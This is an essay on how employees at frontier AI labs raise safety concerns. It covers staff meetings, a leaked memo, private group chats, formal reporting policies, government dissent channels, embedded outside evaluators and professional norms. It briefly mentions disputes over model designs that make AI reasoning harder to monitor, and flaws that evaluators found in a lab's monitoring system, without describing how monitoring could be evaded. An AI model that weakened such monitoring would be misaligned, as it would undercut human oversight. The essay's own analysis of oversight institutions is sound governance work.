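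### Questions in front of everyone

At an all-staff meeting, unlike in chat, an executive who avoids an employee's question has to do so in front of the whole company. At Anthropic, Amodei holds one every two weeks, known as a "Dario Vision Quest". He brings a three- or four-page document and talks for an hour about products, the AI industry and geopolitics (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*). A large part of the company attends in person or by video. Amodei also takes questions from staff and says he avoids "corpo speak", the defensive language that companies often use in public.

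These meetings are much better at spreading the chief executive's views than at collecting anyone else's. If he leaves half an hour for questions and each takes two minutes, staff can ask 15 questions a meeting, or 390 a year. At that rate, a company of 5,000 would need almost 13 years to give everyone one turn. Staff could vote beforehand on which questions to ask, but a worry that only a few specialists understand would probably lose to a question about office space or the share price.

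Executives can also make commitments at staff meetings. In September 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow development alongside rival labs, according to two people who were there. Employees could later hold him to that, although the condition means OpenAI need not slow down if its rivals don't.

### Amodei's leaked memo

A memo can make a longer argument than a question at a meeting can, and its author chooses who reads it first. While at OpenAI, Amodei often wrote memos on a computer with no network connection, then printed copies for colleagues. By 2026 he was writing to his own staff on Slack.

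On February 27, 2026, Anthropic's talks with the Department of War collapsed. The department wanted permission for "any lawful use" of Anthropic's models, but Anthropic had refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI accepted the department's wording within hours, but said its contract made clear that domestic surveillance was unlawful. Amodei then wrote an angry memo, which apparently went to everyone at Anthropic over Slack (Goldman, 2026, *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*). He called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater", and many of Altman's comments "straight up lies". He also told staff that part of the trouble was his refusal to donate to President Trump or give him "dictator-style" praise.

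The memo reached the news site The Information, which published its contents the following week. Amodei had described OpenAI's employees as "gullible", although many of them had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position on military use. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that people who had been sympathetic to Anthropic criticised him. The memo also jeopardised negotiations with the government, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026). On March 5 Amodei apologised for the memo's tone and said that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He added that Anthropic had not leaked it or asked anyone else to.

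The day before he wrote the memo, Fortune published his explanation that he could be "entirely unfiltered" with employees because the company tried to hire people it trusted. Such trust is harder to rely on as the audience grows. Suppose each reader has a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaking a memo, and readers decide independently. The chance of a leak is about 1 percent with 50 readers, 39 percent with 2,500 and 63 percent with 5,000, even though nobody has become less trustworthy. An executive who sends a memo to thousands of people should expect journalists to read it, and a sensible one will start writing with journalists in mind.

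Employees can dispute their leaders' real reasons in safety debates only if they know what those reasons are. Anthropic's staff learned within hours how their chief executive saw the failed deal, including views he would not have put in a press release. If executives respond to leaks by sending only polished messages, staff will only be able to dispute the official reasons. Frank discussion may then move to a smaller group of senior people that excludes ordinary employees.

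It is less clear that this happened to Amodei. The New York Sun's *Anthropic CEO Apologizes to Administration Over Leaked Memo* reports that he said it had been wrong to write a "casual" memo about the dispute. But the newspaper profile published that summer describes frank talks every two weeks and open arguments on Slack. It also quotes an internal message from 2025 in which he defended taking money from Gulf states, so the memo was not his first message to leak. He may think that candour is worth an occasional embarrassment.

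Internal messages can leak years after they were written. While he was at OpenAI, Amodei suggested immersive video games as a way to calm political unrest caused by AI taking jobs. The idea circulated on Slack, and it resurfaced in the press in 2026, six years after he left, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*. Staff should be able to try out half-formed ideas on colleagues, but many will hesitate if a reporter may read them years later.

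### Group chats and dinners in September 2026

After Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on Tuesday, September 8, AI workers began messaging each other about it. The New York Times spoke to a dozen employees at several companies about what followed, and The Irish Times republished its article. In a group chat among Anthropic workers, one wrote, "It's what we've all been saying". Another wrote approvingly, "Jacob took the group chat public".

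Researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google were also going through Coxon's posts. Many people talked in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners, hoping to organise and raise awareness of the risks. Nine people said that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already gathered after the Hugging Face break-in in July to discuss what to do, and many agreed that companies were building AI too rapidly. By September some were joking that they had lost count of the private safety chats they belonged to and the open letters they had signed. Former and current staff also started more organised efforts, such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff.

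Some workers then began urging top executives to pause development until the technology had proper safeguards, according to six of the newspaper's sources. Altman told his staff that week that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals, and that Saturday Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing for a slower pace. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also supported the effort.

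The dinners and chats did not necessarily change the executives' minds in four days. Amodei's essay is so long that he may well have been working on it before Coxon resigned, and both he and Altman had been warning about AI for years. Employees were also only one of several pressures on the executives. Coxon's posts had become a public sensation, and members of Congress were calling for investigations. The article does not establish what any executive said in reply to the staff who asked for a pause.

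The article also doesn't reliably show how many people took part. A dozen sources can show that these conversations happened at several companies, but workers who talk to a reporter about safety are probably more worried than average. Six sources said that some workers had appealed to executives, but six is not a count of the workers who did so. The article covers Meta and Google in less detail than Anthropic and OpenAI, and describes no staff discussions at xAI, Musk's AI company.

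Even so, it makes sense that staff would talk privately before approaching executives. Most of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed about their silence had coworkers with the same unspoken concern. In a private chat, employees can find out that others share their concern. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the newspaper that people had long kept quiet because they were "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist". An employee who knows that 20 colleagues agree with her has less reason to fear this, and may be readier to approach an executive. After Coxon resigned, some staff went straight to the public. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, for example, wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone.

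### What a busy chat leaves out

Labs point to constant internal argument as a sign of health. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak and colleagues wrote that until then they had been able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly. This is better evidence than the labs' own word, because people with a grievance against a company have little reason to invent a compliment about it. thezvi records an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy that I’m allowed to say" so.

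However, an open culture can depend on management's permission, and it can end if management withdraws that permission or staff think it has. OpenAI says that it did not dismiss the three for raising concerns. When thezvi wrote about the dismissals, many outsiders had taken a side, but nobody then working at OpenAI had commented. Some employees may have been afraid, while others may have believed the company or thought it wrong to discuss former colleagues.

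Judgments based on chat have the same problem, because chat shows only the views of people who choose to post. A channel with 300 angry posts a day could have 30 authors, and it doesn't show the views of staff who stay silent because they are burnt out, afraid of looking alarmist or busy with a training run. Frankness can also put people off speaking. Quiroz-Gutierrez compares Amodei's style to the "radical transparency" of Ray Dalio, who founded the investment firm Bridgewater and encourages staff to criticise even senior people, and mentions critics who think such blunt talk could make employees more closed off. A confident senior engineer may be far more comfortable arguing publicly with the chief executive than someone in her second month.

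A reply from a senior person is a good sign, but it doesn't show whether the employee could still have changed the decision. In the same week that Fortune described Amodei's openness with staff, Anthropic dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy a pledge to stop training beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. Outsiders don't know whether employees saw a draft in time to argue for keeping the pledge, or heard about the change only after the leaders had decided. Former employees and others familiar with Anthropic said in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that the company has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown.

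A reviewer could check whether open chat influences decisions by picking 20 serious concerns from a year of it and finding out, for each one, whether someone with authority over the decision read it, whether that person answered before deciding, and whether anything changed. It would be a bad result if no decision-maker had read any of them, however good the arguments were. Anthropic might be well placed to try this, since Amodei's long Slack posts and the replies to them form a running archive, according to Founded's *Inside the $380 billion AI lab, hard decisions are discussed openly*, an article on a minor business site. The check would miss concerns that people raised only in private.

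People can speak more candidly in private groups, especially when they are unsure of their own view, but these groups tend to gather people who already agree. Worried researchers in an encrypted chat may never hear from the engineer who could explain that an alarming test result came from a bug. If they don't raise their concerns outside the chat, the manager who could delay the launch may think that nobody objects.

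Private groups also protect staff less than they seem to. Any member can take a screenshot, and an employer may ask to see a member's phone. OpenAI asked to see the three researchers' phones before dismissing them, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Members can also talk to journalists. By November 2026, more than two dozen sources had told Axios about disagreements over advanced models, Mint reports.

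Private groups work best for safety when someone takes their argument outside the group. A group could agree on a short statement of its concern, remove anything that identifies the members, and send one person to present it to the executive who will decide. That person takes most of the risk, so it helps if she is senior or hard to replace. She should also bring the best objection the group has heard, and if it hasn't heard any, she should show the argument to someone who disagrees first.

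## Formal channels, and when discussion counts as deliberation

A group that sends one of its members to argue with an executive still depends on that executive's goodwill. A formal channel should reduce this dependence. It is a written procedure for raising a concern, with a named recipient and usually a duty to investigate. But a lab can have such a procedure and never reconsider a decision because of it.

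Whether a discussion counts as deliberation depends on three tests, and a fourth is worth adding:

- **Information:** the people taking part know the facts that matter, such as the test results.
- **Reasons:** someone with authority over the decision answers objections with an argument.
- **Timing:** the decision is still open when the answer comes.
- **Appeal:** an employee who gets a poor answer can take the matter to someone who did not make the decision.

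Two colleagues can deliberate without an appeal, but in a company without one, the executive who made a decision may be the only judge of whether she has answered the objections to it. None of the four tests requires the employee to win. A lab could pass them all and still release a model over an employee's objection, and it could cancel the release without passing any of them if the chief executive simply became afraid to go ahead.

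### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI has run an anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, since April 2024 and published a revised Raising Concerns Policy on January 12, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The policy separates misconduct from AI safety concerns and handles them quite differently.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Breaches of law or company policy, including intentional breaches of AI safety policies | A good-faith worry that a model or product could cause harm |
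| First reply | Within two business days, as a target | No stated deadline |
| What the company does | An investigator gathers documents, interviews people and looks for a violation | The Compliance team and subject experts check whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
| Who else may hear of it | The board's Audit Committee | Senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |
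| What the employee learns | An update within 30 days, then the outcome | That the review has ended, and the outcome "to the extent appropriate" |

OpenAI states that the safety review is not a formal investigation. The review does directly address the information test, since Compliance has to ask whether the decision-makers knew enough. But Compliance may close the case once it finds that the appropriate people were involved, and those people do not have to answer the objection itself.

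How a report is classified can therefore matter a lot. OpenAI gives a breach of its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but counts an intentional breach of a safety policy as misconduct. An engineer who notices that a team skipped a required test often won't know whether this was intentional, yet the team's intent may determine whether anyone investigates.

AIWI, a non-profit that advises insiders at AI companies, assessed OpenAI's revised policy in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) and called it the most comprehensive that any frontier lab has published. It found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations on the previous version. But it found no way for employees to appeal an outcome they disagree with or to go directly to the board's committee, and it could not tell how independent Compliance is of executives. AIWI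 also praises the new deadlines, but in OpenAI's text they are part of the misconduct procedure.

Timing is the weakest point. Astra was released two days after its public Critical rating. Even under the faster misconduct timetable, an employee who raised a concern in those two days could have counted on only an acknowledgement before the release.

Staff have another right that could help them object earlier. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, they can request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. A summary may show that a score looks odd, but probably not why. It also helps only those who know a review is under way and get the summary before the launch. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To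 Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the right may change.

OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in the ordinary course of work, because resolving them takes a lot of context. This seems sensible, since a compliance officer is unlikely to settle a dispute about reinforcement learning better than the people who run it. The company asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether it came from good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If it did, disagreement alone does not mean that something has gone wrong. That is fair too, but employees who weren't part of the discussion can't judge the reasoning unless someone shows it to them.

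Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed, had ample access to senior people through ordinary channels. In the summer of 2026, he posted a link to a proposal against models that are harder to monitor in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist. Hindustan Times reports that by August he and others had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He reached informed people with authority while the industry was still debating such designs, but it is not publicly known whether he got a reasoned answer.

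After the dismissals, which OpenAI attributes to the handling of sensitive information, Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter, in effect an improvised appeal, to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to circulate the letter internally and to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

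Anthropic's procedure is narrower and covers possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the October 2024 version of that policy, the company promised staff an anonymous way to report these to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised to investigate reports, protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and provide a route to the board when a report concerns the officer's own conduct. According to AIWI, Anthropic later published a separate policy on reporting such breaches.

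The route to the board matters because the same officer helps approve the company's risk reports. Without it, an employee who thought the officer had approved a report improperly would have to take that complaint to him. The route does not help an employee who objects to a judgment the officer made within the rules.

Staff also can't use a procedure for reporting breaches to argue that the rules are too weak. When Anthropic removed its pledge to pause training, an employee who thought this reckless had no breach to report, because the company had changed the policy. She could object on Slack or at a staff meeting, but the formal procedure covered only compliance with the current policy.

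AIWI found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published whistleblowing policies by January 2026. Google's general code of conduct encourages employees to speak up about wrongdoing, and Google DeepMind may have good internal procedures for safety concerns. But outsiders, including people deciding whether to work there, can't check those procedures against the four tests.

### What scores for safety frameworks measure

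*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scores the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Its section on governance has six parts: decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, transparency, and risk culture, which includes speak-up culture.

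Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The median for governance alone was 20 percent, but a company that adopted the best practice in the group on each criterion would have scored 75 percent. No other section had such a large gap. Companies could therefore improve their governance substantially by copying each other, without waiting for new research.

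Some of the detailed results bear on whether staff could appeal a decision. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, whom an employee might approach outside her own line of management. Anthropic scored 75 percent for having a dedicated executive responsible for risk, while the median was zero. Stelling and colleagues also found that many frameworks leave unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it, and an employee who can't find out who made a decision can hardly appeal it.

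Many companies also made vague promises, writing that they "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, but what counts as a violation is unsettled. If a company promised only to consider a pause, it could do so briefly and continue development, and an employee would have nothing to report.

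These scores measure written commitments, so a lab could do well even if its staff are afraid to speak up, or score zero if its staff argue freely but nothing is written down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ from the documents and that scoring involves judgment. The results are best read as a list of promises that staff can hold their employers to.

### Two government procedures

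Some public bodies have much longer experience with formal dissent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has let staff object at two stages. An engineer who disagrees with a draft can refuse to concur, and her written objection then goes with the draft to the official who signs it. Once the agency has taken a position, she can file a Differing Professional Opinion. Under the agency's Management Directive 10.159, as it worked in the 2010s, that process ran roughly as follows:

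1. The employee first tries to settle the disagreement informally with her managers.
2. She submits a written account of the agency's position, her own position and what could happen if the agency ignores it.
3. A programme manager checks that it concerns the agency's work and is not a personal grievance.
4. A senior manager appoints a panel, usually of three people who were not involved in the original decision, including one from a list that the employee proposes.
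5. The panel agrees on a summary of the issue with her, investigates and recommends an answer.
6. The senior manager decides in writing, and the employee can appeal to a higher official.

The agency then publishes a short summary, and the employee can ask it to release the file.

Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the process in 2013. He argued that new findings about nearby faults meant the plant no longer met the earthquake requirements of its licence, and that it should not run until its owner had resolved this. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in 2014. He did get a detailed answer from people who had studied his argument, and the public could eventually read both. But the plant kept running throughout, so the process did not suspend the decision he was disputing. His defeat doesn't show how often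 staff succeed, or whether he was right.

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, for employees who disagree with foreign policy. The department's Foreign Affairs Manual sets out a simpler procedure:

1. One or more employees write a message about a question of policy. Complaints about management don't qualify.
2. They send it through the channel, and an ambassador who dislikes it may not block it.
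3. The Policy Planning Staff, an office that advises the secretary of state, acknowledges it within two working days and passes it to the secretary and other senior officials.
4. The same office sends a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days.

The rules forbid reprisals but provide no appeal.

In 2016, 51 diplomats used the channel to call for American air strikes against the Syrian government, but the policy did not change. In 2017, about 1,000 people signed a message against President Trump's travel ban. The White House press secretary responded that officials who objected should get with the programme or go. His response could easily have frightened people who were thinking of signing the next message, though it was not a reprisal against any named person.

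In July 2021, 23 employees at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urged the State Department to speed up its evacuation plans. Kabul fell about a month later. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said that he had read and answered the message and that the department was already doing some of what it recommended. On the normal timetable, even a prompt reply would have arrived after the city fell. These three messages are well known because they leaked, so they may not be representative, since a message that quietly persuaded someone would have attracted much less attention.

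| Procedure | Information | Reasons | Timing | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety concern | Compliance checks what the decision-makers knew | No promise of a reply from the decision-maker | No deadline and no automatic delay | None stated |
| Anthropic, breach of its scaling policy | The company investigates the report | Corrective action if it confirms a breach | Often after the event | To the board, if the report concerns the officer |
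| NRC, Differing Professional Opinion | A panel investigates | Written decision | After the agency has taken a position | To a higher official |
| State Department, Dissent Channel | Whatever the writers know | Written reply | Policy continues in the meantime | None |

A lab could copy the NRC's refusal to concur almost unchanged. An engineer who helped test a model and disagreed with the capability report would write a page explaining why, and the Safety Advisory Group would receive it with the report, before giving its advice. Writing the page would take perhaps an afternoon. Leaders could still overrule her, but they could not later claim that they had never heard her argument.

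A panel that includes one person the employee chooses would also be useful, although it would have to finish within days because labs release models so quickly. For a model rated High or Critical, the company could agree not to launch until the panel had finished. The process would need a way to reject frivolous objections, or one stubborn person could delay every release.

Other features depend on the setting. Federal employees have civil service protections, and Congress can demand an agency's records. Panel members at a lab would all answer to the same chief executive and may own shares that would gain from the launch. The NRC can publish a file about an earthquake fault more easily than a lab can publish one about the design of its best model. A lab could still show an edited version of the file to all staff and tell the public how many objections it had received and upheld.

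In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers what would happen if the US government took over the development of very advanced AI. She recommends a dissent channel that must resolve disputes as well as record them, with a surrogate who argues the case so that the dissenter can remain anonymous. A surrogate could also help at a private lab, because a technical objection often reveals its author. But the surrogate would need to understand the evidence well enough to answer follow-up questions, and few people may be able to do that on a specialised subject.

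Hastings-Woodhouse also wants an emergency channel, modelled on CRITIC, the system American agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. According to a declassified report she cites, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. A similar channel might have helped OpenAI with the warning signs of May 2026, when a procedure for disagreements would have been little use.

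### Evaluators inside the building

An employee who doesn't trust her managers may prefer to talk to an outsider. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

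METR had already interviewed key Anthropic employees for a review in 2025. But formal interviews include only the people someone thought to invite. An evaluator working in the office may also hear from others, such as a junior engineer who has found an odd transcript.

Staff may not share customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the internal design of a model) with METR. Anthropic says that architecture carries a high risk of leaking. However, the researchers OpenAI dismissed were worried about architectures that would make a model's reasoning harder to follow. An Anthropic researcher with the same worry could presumably tell METR that monitoring had become less reliable, but not describe the design change that caused it.

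An employee would also need to know which evaluator she was talking to. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit with a lower level of access, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic could therefore prevent SecureBio from publishing a concern that an employee had raised with it.

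OpenAI's first attempt gave staff much less opportunity to approach evaluators. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher between July 21 and August 11. The researchers had an escort on site and access to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

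OpenAI's November agreements are more generous in some ways. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, with the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. According to Apollo's terms, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

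Ordinary employees still can't talk freely to the assessors. If someone not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That would deter the employees who were afraid of their managers. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally.

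The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Privacy would help staff who are afraid to speak, as would the clear rules on outside contacts that Korbak and colleagues requested.

Evaluators can give decision-makers better information, and publishing a report may put pressure on executives to explain their decisions. But an evaluator like METR can't offer employees a full appeal, because at Anthropic it can only inspect, ask questions and publish. If METR agreed with an employee that a launch was unsafe, Anthropic's leaders could still go ahead.

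### Channels that absorb dissent

Critics argue that formal channels can make dissent harmless. The historian Hannah Gurman argued in *The Other Plumbers Unit* (2011) that officials used the Dissent Channel to contain disagreement. Hirschman, drawing on an account by the former White House official James Thomson, described how this happened to individual doubters in President Johnson's administration who became its official dissenters on Vietnam. Saying what they thought eased their consciences, and their colleagues could feel that they had heard the other side. But everyone knew in advance what the dissenters would say, so their views were easy to discount.

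Something similar could happen at a lab. An engineer files a report about a launch, Compliance confirms that the appropriate leaders were involved, and the launch goes ahead. The engineer has done what the company asks of a responsible employee, so she may feel less need to resign or organise her colleagues. The executives can say the process worked. Without the channel, she might have gone to a board member and caused more trouble.

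This objection is strongest against a channel that carries no duty to give reasons. It is weaker against channels in general, because without them many people would have said nothing. Using an anonymous line is less daunting for a frightened employee than confronting a board member. A written report also makes it harder for leaders to claim later that nobody warned them. Members of Congress could demand the Kabul message only because diplomats had put their warning in writing.

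A lab's record should show which effect is larger. Suppose, for illustration, that a fair review would change something in one case out of ten, and that the cases are independent. Ten reports in a row would then change nothing about 35 percent of the time, so that result could easily be bad luck. Thirty in a row would change nothing only about 4 percent of the time, and staff would have good reason to suspect that the reviews were a formality. The calculation depends on the quality of the reports, because even a fair review should change nothing in response to foolish objections.

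Staff can make this judgment only if the company tells them how many safety concerns it received, how many it answered before the decision, and how many led to a change. AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's policy about reporting such activity to the board, employees or the public. Without these numbers, an employee deciding whether to use the channel would have to rely on what she has heard from colleagues, who may know of only one or two cases.

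## Professional norms among AI researchers and engineers

An employee deciding whether to report a concern will also consider what her colleagues would think of her. Professional norms are expectations, shared by people who do the same kind of work, about how they should behave. People enforce these norms mainly through reputation. Someone who breaks one may find that fewer colleagues want her on their projects or will recommend her for a job.

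Suppose an engineer discovers that her team skipped a safety test. There is a professional norm against hiding this only if other engineers would think less of her for doing so. Such a norm is separate from the law, which may allow a state to fine the company, and from any personal conviction she may have that keeping quiet would be cowardly. It is also separate from a company rule such as OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, which may give her somewhere to report the skipped test but which the company can rewrite whenever it likes.

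A company can encourage a norm, but announcing one doesn't create it. OpenAI introduced its policy with the statement that "rigorous debate about AI is essential" to making AI safe. Staff will look at what happens to the colleagues who debate most rigorously to judge whether that is true of their workplace.

### Codes without a licence

A doctor needs a licence to practise, and a medical board can take it away. That threat restrains her, but it also helps her refuse an unsafe instruction, because she can tell the hospital that obeying might end her career. American states also license the engineers who approve plans for bridges and buildings. The National Society of Professional Engineers tells its members that if someone endangers life or property by overruling their judgment, they must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. But many engineers at American manufacturers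 work legally without a licence, and boards often act only after something has gone wrong.

Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, and no professional body can bar a researcher from doing so. The council that runs licensing exams for American engineers introduced one for software in 2013, then dropped it in 2019 because so few people sat it.

The best-known code for computing comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society. Under the 2018 version, members must report signs of risks that might cause harm, and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders don't act. The code also includes a warning that careless or misguided reporting can itself do harm. Its wording strongly supports lab researchers who want to raise concerns, but it binds only people who choose to join the ACM, and the heaviest penalty is expulsion, which doesn't prevent anyone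 from working at a frontier lab.

The ACM code of ethics may have little effect even on people who have it in front of them. In a 2018 study, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical dilemmas and asked what they would do. Telling some of them to consider the code had no observed effect on their answers. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) also argues that codes guide engineers poorly, and proposes that teams weigh ethical questions during development, concentrating on the choices they control. This would help an engineer who is designing a safety test much more than one who objects to a decision executives have already made.

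Licensing AI researchers would also be difficult because a licensing board needs an agreed standard of competent work. Engineers broadly agree on how to calculate the load on a bridge, while alignment researchers still dispute what evidence would show that a model is safe. A board set up now might discipline researchers for holding a minority view.

### Norms of open criticism

Researchers bring some norms from science. The sociologist Robert Merton described four in 1942. As *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) summarises them, scientists should share their findings, judge claims by their method rather than by who made them, set aside their own interests, and subject everyone's claims to organised scepticism. Under these norms, a new recruit who finds a mistake in the chief scientist's evaluation should point it out, and the chief scientist should be grateful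 for the correction.

Navaie coded ten alignment papers to see how far researchers follow such norms in print. Nine discussed limitations or remaining risk in substance, but none of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. He did the coding alone, and with so few papers the true share with independent checks could be as high as about 28 percent. Labs may also check each other's work privately. Still, the difference is plausible, because repeating a colleague's experiment uses scarce computing time and may embarrass the colleague, whereas a paragraph on limitations is quick to write and unlikely to offend anyone.

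Publishing gives researchers an audience their employer doesn't control, but they need the employer's permission to publish. In 2020 Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. She objected and soon left the company. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her.

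Demanding evidence is usually a healthy norm, but it can also silence people. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, argues that the field's dominant practices give authority to what people can measure and push aside complaints based on experience. At a lab, an engineer with a benchmark score will tend to win an argument against one who has read 200 transcripts and thinks something is wrong, even when the benchmark is poor.

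### Secrecy, loyalty and "Whose job is this?"

Most evidence on the norms that restrain people comes from interviews at ordinary technology companies. Three of the most useful studies are *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) and *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023). Most participants in the first and third worked on "responsible AI", which covers problems such as biased algorithms. None of the studies set out to sample frontier labs.

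| Study | Who took part | Method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people at 19 organisations | Interviews in late 2019 | Participants recommended each other |
| Widder and colleagues | 115 software engineers, 21 of whom also gave interviews | Open-ended survey in 2022, then interviews | People with ethical concerns chose to reply |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers | Interviews, plus about 40 hours at talks and other events in 2022 | The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined |

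Some people who declined to speak to Ali and colleagues cited confidentiality agreements or their company's lawyers. The norm of secrecy therefore affects the research too, and the most constrained workers are probably missing from it.

Many of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said that responsible AI could be a "taboo topic" at work. One recalled running into the question "Whose job is this?" Of the 26 interviewees, 11 did this work outside their official jobs, and volunteers struggled to get credit for it in performance reviews.

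A dedicated team doesn't fully solve the problem, because everyone else can then stop thinking about it. Ali and colleagues heard of product teams that treated ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to pass all the work to the ethics staff, even when only the product team understood the model. One director told them he had never felt a need to consult his company's fairness team. He said ethical issues rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised it for racial bias in its algorithms. The equivalent at a frontier lab would be an engineer who sees a model behave strangely during training and assumes the alignment team already knows.

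Dedicated staff also need authority. Ali and colleagues call their interviewees "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win each change by persuasion. One of them rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help make a better product. This often works, but it gives her little to say when a product is both profitable and harmful. An intern at another company had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing harmful activity. He never saw anyone find evidence that concrete. His team had three bosses during his three months there, which also made it hard to learn from past attempts.

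Loyalty to a team can also discourage people from raising concerns. Respondents told Widder and colleagues that hostile managers made it harder to speak up, but a few said the same of friendly ones. One explained, "The boss was a friendly chap." Another found it easier to object while working remotely because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

The subject of a concern strongly affects whether staff raise it and how the company responds. Widder and colleagues sort concerns by how much of the business they call into question: a bug, a deliberate feature, a whole product, or the company's reason for existing. When one engineer they interviewed reported a bug in software for simulating construction cranes, the company investigated eagerly and found a data entry error. Later he objected to a deliberate feature, warning that rounding off map coordinates could wrongly deny people flood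 insurance. He suggested a third answer for borderline properties, "maybe need to check further". The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. An employee of a payday lender saw no point in raising his concern, because "you're actually asking to shut down the business".

The norm of open criticism seems to protect people who find errors much better than people who question goals. Older research on silence similarly found that employees could discuss particular tasks more easily than the organisation's direction. Many disputes at frontier labs are about goals, such as whether anyone should train the next model yet.

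Some people acted on their objections without voicing them. One survey respondent, asked to build a system for getting past spam filters, deliberately built a bad one. He followed his conscience, but his managers did not learn of his objection, and a colleague with the same worry could not have known that he shared it.

### Evidence from frontier labs

Conditions may have improved since these interviews. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) review 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. They find that practitioners have become more aware of responsible AI and that the work has become more professional and routine, while training and organisational support remain uneven. Of these studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the research describes workers' difficulties in detail but offers little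 proof of what would remove them.

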